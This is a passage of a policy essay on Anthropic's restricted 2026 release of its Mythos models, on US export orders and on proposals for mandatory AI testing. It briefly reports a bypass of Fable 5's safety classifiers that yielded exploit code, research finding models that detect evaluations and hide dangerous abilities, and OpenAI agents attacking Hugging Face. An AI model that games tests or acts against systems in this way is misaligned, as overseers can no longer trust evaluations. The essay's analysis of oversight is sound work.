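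According to Lapshin and Kotova, Amodei believes that no company or country should control such technology alone. However, although the partners could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic alone decided who joined and who had to wait. Amodei had acknowledged this sort of problem on 60 Minutes in November 2025. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and when the interviewer asked who had elected him, he agreed that nobody had, according to Fortune (2025).

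### The first 50 organisations

About 50 organisations had access in April. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. The NSA had access even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon later confirmed that it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

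GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that CISA still had no access in late April. That is odd for a defensive programme, because a spying agency, which may want to exploit flaws as well as fix them, had the model before the agency that coordinates the country's civilian cyber defence.

At first Anthropic also restricted what partners could tell outsiders about the flaws they found. Computing reports that after criticism, Anthropic let them share information with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. This mattered outside the programme because a flaw that one partner finds in a shared component may also be in other organisations' software.

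### Uninvited users

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview without authorization on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source said the members had not used it for cybersecurity. The source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor.

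Nobody reported any harm, but the group apparently had the model for two weeks before the public learned of it. A criminal gang could have used that time to build exploits. The lapse is weaker evidence of the danger of sharing the model with partners, because the weak point seems to have been one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and a company that shared its model with nobody would still need suppliers.

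### How governments reacted

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks on 7 April, the day of the announcement. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so most of the others probably could not yet try the model on their own systems.

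On 17 April Amodei met officials at the White House. GZERO Media noticed a friendlier tone afterwards and suggested that the administration might want Mythos for itself. By 29 April officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the supply-chain label and use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

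Officials in other countries had to prepare for a model that most could not use or inspect. Browne reports that the European Central Bank began questioning banks about their digital safeguards. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said ministers had discussed Mythos extensively at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Washington. He compared it to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, but said the strait's location and size were known.

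Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon against China, and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Amodei had given them some reason for concern when he told Thornhill that democracies could use the model to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes.

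### Two expansions in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Five weeks earlier, the White House had opposed adding roughly half that number. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision followed several weeks of work with the US government and others. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

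A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, which has additional safeguards, went to the general public. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and each answer for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens if someone seems to be using Fable 5's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

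Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. If Ruth asked Fable 5 to search her own booking program for flaws, Opus 4.8 would probably answer instead, because a classifier cannot easily tell her from an attacker who has copied her code. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model in June, but without its full hacking ability.

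Anthropic's statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. In the first, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards to release such a model to everyone. In the second, it said its safeguards were ready. The first statement was probably out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private companies. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release its best model soon, since it had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch (Fortune, 2026).

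Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that probably no developer could make such a bypass impossible, and that it aimed to make one slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

### The order of 12 June

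At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

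The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found it. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

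Anthropic argued that this was a minor lapse. When it repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't weigh it against the government's because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, officials had not published the order.

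Even if the bypass was serious, the order was a poor remedy. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and the order did not forbid American customers from using either model. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had it without the cyber safeguards and were using it for defence. Limiting foreign access makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services.

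The legal grounds suggest this was at least part of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the department relied on two powers. One lets it set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

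Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had stated in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

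Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic instead, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. His criticism is unfair to Anthropic if its warnings were accurate, but it identifies a real drawback of making them. Amodei had wanted governments to take Mythos seriously, and the administration did so without the transparent legal process that Anthropic says it supports.

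On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

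Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. When the order ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and was still discussing access for its other domestic and foreign partners with the government.

Amodei's claim about shared control looks different after this episode. One company decided in April who could use the model, and in June a single government showed that it could cut off everyone's access within hours. Neither had to consult the European, Canadian or Australian organisations that depended on these decisions.

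### Access by application

On 21 August Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Business customers of Claude Security could have it scan code they owned and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic also planned to build the model into other companies' security products. Someone who receives only a patch cannot ask the model for an exploit, so Anthropic can help many more defenders this way at much lower risk. The company promised a further $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

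On 6 October Anthropic replaced its invitation system with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The expansion added Mythos 5.1 to the program, which had covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
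| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to the third level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists open-source maintainers among the intended users of the first level, so Ruth could apply with a paid account and government identification. She would also have to meet the program's security rules and let Anthropic keep records of her use to monitor for misuse.

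This is much fairer than choosing partners privately, because applicants can read the criteria and try again after a refusal. But Anthropic still makes the decisions and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. Other governments have no stated role, even when their own power grids are involved.

### The four months

Amodei defended the delay on 21 October in a post on X, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, summarises him as saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, from February, when it first had Mythos-class models, to their general release in June.

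His arithmetic is about right. The public release on 9 June came three and a half to a little over four months after February, depending on which day in February he meant. But it came only nine weeks after the announcement on 7 April. Not all of the time before April was a sacrifice, because a company has to test any new model before selling it.

Four months also understates the wait for people who wanted to use Mythos's hacking ability for defence. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it blocked most of Fable 5's hacking ability when it released that model to the public. These people had to wait until October unless Anthropic had accepted them into one of its earlier programmes.

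Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. That is plausible, since OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in April while Anthropic's best model was unavailable to most customers. Anthropic could still earn money from Mythos Preview, because Glasswing members could pay for it once their credits ran out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access lets both companies limit the danger of their models and still make money from them.

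### Who was left out

Alastair MacGibbon, a former Australian e-safety commissioner, met Anthropic's representatives in Sydney in April. According to Browne, MacGibbon told reporters that the representatives were right about the problem but wrong about the solution, because letting the company choose who got its information would leave systems everywhere exposed. He wanted Australian organisations to have early access to the Glasswing tools.

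Anthropic's main answer, in its June announcement, was that it had chosen partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few partners, but it puts countries with small populations at a disadvantage. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Australians could not affect 100 million, however severe it was.

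Smaller defenders had similar trouble getting access. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, a process that favours those with the staff and contacts to lobby. Even Stenberg, curl's lead developer, never received the access he had signed up for. Anthropic accepted that the programme was too small. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but that it could not give them direct access until it had better safeguards.

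The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the broader objection that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies. It argues that the June order showed other countries how easily Washington could cut them off, and that some may turn to Chinese models as a result. It also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairs, at a time when the Trump administration was proposing to cut CISA's budget by $700 million. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

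That concession matters because in April the alternative was to release Mythos Preview without safeguards that Anthropic trusted. The restriction also need not compete with repairs, since its purpose was to allow time for them. But the objection becomes stronger the longer the restriction lasts. Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, more than a month before Anthropic opened Mythos to applications from individuals. Maintainers who had to wait until October had no head start over anyone who downloaded that model, while the largest software companies had more than four months.

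## Amodei's case for mandatory testing, and his critics

In April Anthropic decided by itself that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general sale, and no American law would have stopped it from putting the model on general sale anyway. Amodei thinks no company should have that choice. According to Lapshin and Kotova's summary of his Financial Times interview, he proposed compulsory testing against standards like those for a car's brakes and seat belts, perhaps set by the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum.

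This sketch left open which models would need testing, what would count as failing, and what would happen to a company that refused. Amodei answered most of these questions in June.

### The June proposal

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he had not asked for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell exactly how, and he feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Because of Mythos Preview, he concluded that the risks were now definite enough for stricter rules.

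Amodei proposes that a qualified outsider test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

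Anthropic released a detailed version of the proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), with the essay. Its rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic had called a computing threshold ten times higher an acceptable starting point when it endorsed California's law.

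These developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, and publish a review that could disagree with the report. A government agency could act if the developer had skipped a required step, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

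Anthropic's proposed testing requirement is weaker than the essay suggests. The FAA approves an aircraft design before the aircraft carries passengers, but Anthropic would require outside evaluation "regularly", not before each release. Its framework is closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. A dangerous model could be on sale for months before an evaluator reviewed it.

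The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, but loss of control of a model would count only if it caused death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack under that clause. Yet Amodei later used the attack to argue for slowing AI development. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, includes any loss of control in its definition.

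### How far a model is like a car

The comparison with cars and aeroplanes is a good argument for having rules at all. Cars are too useful to ban and most journeys end safely, but a bad design can kill people who never chose it. Similarly, most people use Claude for ordinary work, but patients whose records leak from one of Ruth's clinics may never have used an AI model, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer one.

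The comparison with car crash tests is less helpful for understanding what a test can establish, because attackers can study a model and return with better methods. Fable 5's safeguards had largely held up in testing, yet Amazon's researchers found a way around them within days of its release. A pass shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work. For this reason, Anthropic's repeated evaluations have an advantage over a single inspection before sale.

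Leading models have also detected evaluations and suppressed dangerous outputs, according to research from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic cited in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). A test can therefore show that a model is able to build a working exploit, but a model that fails the test may be hiding that ability.

Ruth and an attacker would use the same skill, so an assessor can't pass or fail a model on its ability alone, and also has to consider who will get it and what safeguards will limit them. Amodei added drugs to the comparison in June, and they are a better match because a regulator can approve a drug on the condition that a doctor supervises its use. Anthropic's three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 work a little like prescriptions.

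In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty car, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 now that people have their own copies. Testing an open-weight model is useful only before publication, so these models need a system closer to the FAA's than Anthropic's framework provides. Even then, Z.ai would be outside an American agency's reach.

Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and may then need tougher rules, but he thinks it is too early to write those rules.

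### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, saying Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily afford to follow. In August, he compared the proposed regulator to a DMV, the type of state office that licenses American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, free of such constraints, moved ahead.

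Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support his claim, since a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however large its model.

Anthropic's position on state laws also counts against the charge. A company that wanted lenient rules would presumably ask Congress to override stricter state laws. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then it would let people sue companies that had complied. OpenAI's rival proposal looks more self-serving on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described the override of state laws in far more detail than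 the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended.

The charge is more convincing in the case of large open-weight developers. If assessors consider safeguards, open-weight models will fail more often. That may be the right result if the models are dangerous, but it will also leave Anthropic with less competition. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but Anthropic's framework has no separate provisions for them.

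There is little evidence yet about queues. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and that Axios reported government clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. Twelve days is a tolerable delay, but one model is too few to show how an agency would cope with many.

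Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This comparison is weak, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. He makes a stronger point about China, which already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

Sacks's nickname is also inaccurate, because a DMV licenses drivers and Amodei wants to test the AI models themselves. Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program is much more like a DMV, since it checks the identity and purposes of people who want access to Mythos.

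### Fear as marketing

Browne quotes a critic who accused Amodei of "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool". Warning that a model can break into anything may make customers more willing to pay for it. But in August the investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres. Both criticisms could be right if the warnings help Anthropic but hurt the rest of the industry.

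Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, partly because of demand for its coding tools. These figures don't establish whether Amodei's warnings increased sales, since the company might have grown just as fast if he had never mentioned cyberattacks.

Amodei writes that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that "better marketing" would not help. In August he said the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. These are reasonable answers to Baker, but they don't address the criticism that Anthropic profits from fear.

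Anthropic may well profit, but that would not make Amodei's warnings false. Its financial interest is a reason to check his claims, and to give them less weight when nobody can. Mozilla itself fixed the Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview, so that result doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty. His figure of "tens of thousands" of flaws in May deserved more suspicion because it did depend on his honesty.

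Those who play down the danger also have commercial interests. VulnCheck and AISLE have products to sell, and Baker invests in technology. Dismissing claims because of such interests would rule out almost everyone in the debate.

Amodei's motives matter more when he proposes a remedy than when he reports facts, because choosing a threshold or an enforcement power takes judgment, and a small change can be worth a great deal to one company. MacGibbon, the former Australian e-safety commissioner, accepted Anthropic's account of the problem but rejected its solution. A critic can likewise oppose mandatory testing while accepting that the flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox are real.

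### Who sets the standard

If the Frontier Model Forum set the standards, the companies that back it would help write the tests they had to pass. They know more about the models than most outsiders, and someone else could assess the results, but even an honest assessment would be of little use if the standards were too low.

By June Anthropic had moved away from this idea. It writes that "self-assessment is not enough" and wants evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient assessor. Its suggested remedies include having the government rate evaluators, assigning them at random in high-stakes cases, and paying them from a common fund.

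Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the government should have to approve any private assessors and must always keep the power to act when they fail. This is sensible because an independent assessor can still be wrong. The practical obstacle, which Anthropic admits, is that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

### Patching first

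The Stimson Center's complaint that restricting access to Mythos distracts from software repairs could also apply to testing laws. Installing software updates promptly protects a clinic whichever AI model an attacker uses, including models already downloaded, which testing laws can't affect.

Anthropic largely agrees. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic writes that these hacking skills will spread well beyond the developers its rules would cover. It recommends helping hospitals, schools and water companies with basic measures such as listing their equipment, installing patches promptly and keeping industrial machinery off the internet. It also wants governments to:

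- pay for the upkeep and security of important open-source software;
- fund the national cybersecurity agency and its partners to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as now, each in under seven days;
- set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure.

Ruth would gain more from the first of these than from any test of Claude. Patching limits the harm from models that already exist, but testing might delay the release of a more dangerous one. Governments could make developers pay most of the cost of testing, so it need not take money away from patching. The two still compete for lawmakers' time, and Amodei's essay devotes far more space to regulating developers than to repairing software.

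### What governments had adopted by December

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

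| | Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's framework | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for large developers | Voluntary |
| Dangers tested | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks |
| How a model qualifies | Public thresholds for computing power and money | Classified threshold |
| Who assesses | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Government agencies |
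| Results | Published, with redactions | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to block a release | Yes, with limits | None |

The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a compulsory system, because such a system would need a government benchmark for dangerous models.

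The American system is less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and had good reason to think that refusing would harm the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only.

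The voluntary framework is also secret. The White House completed it by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as assessors.

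The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including limits on speech. The warning also applies to Amodei's proposal, which would give the government that power. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. The Trump administration has shown that it can delay a release, which is part of the power Amodei asked for, but it has published no comparable limits on itself.

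Congress has been slower. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

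*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release of an advanced model, which is closer to the FAA's system than Anthropic's own framework is. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they comply, the outside scrutiny Amodei asked for will be in place before Congress has voted on it.

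American states have mostly settled for disclosure requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those that passed are modest and resemble existing industry practice. Such laws are therefore unlikely to change how companies release a model like Mythos.

The European Union has gone further towards compulsory testing. Mills reports that the evaluation requirements in its AI Act have applied since August 2025, and that its AI Office can demand access to source code and model weights. Australia dropped plans for mandatory guardrails in 2025. It now has a bill that would require independent evaluations, but parliament has not passed it.

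Britain's AISI produced some of the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview, but no British law requires developers to submit their models for testing. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for such a law, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed elsewhere if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Britain's access already depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and it reversed that request only in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
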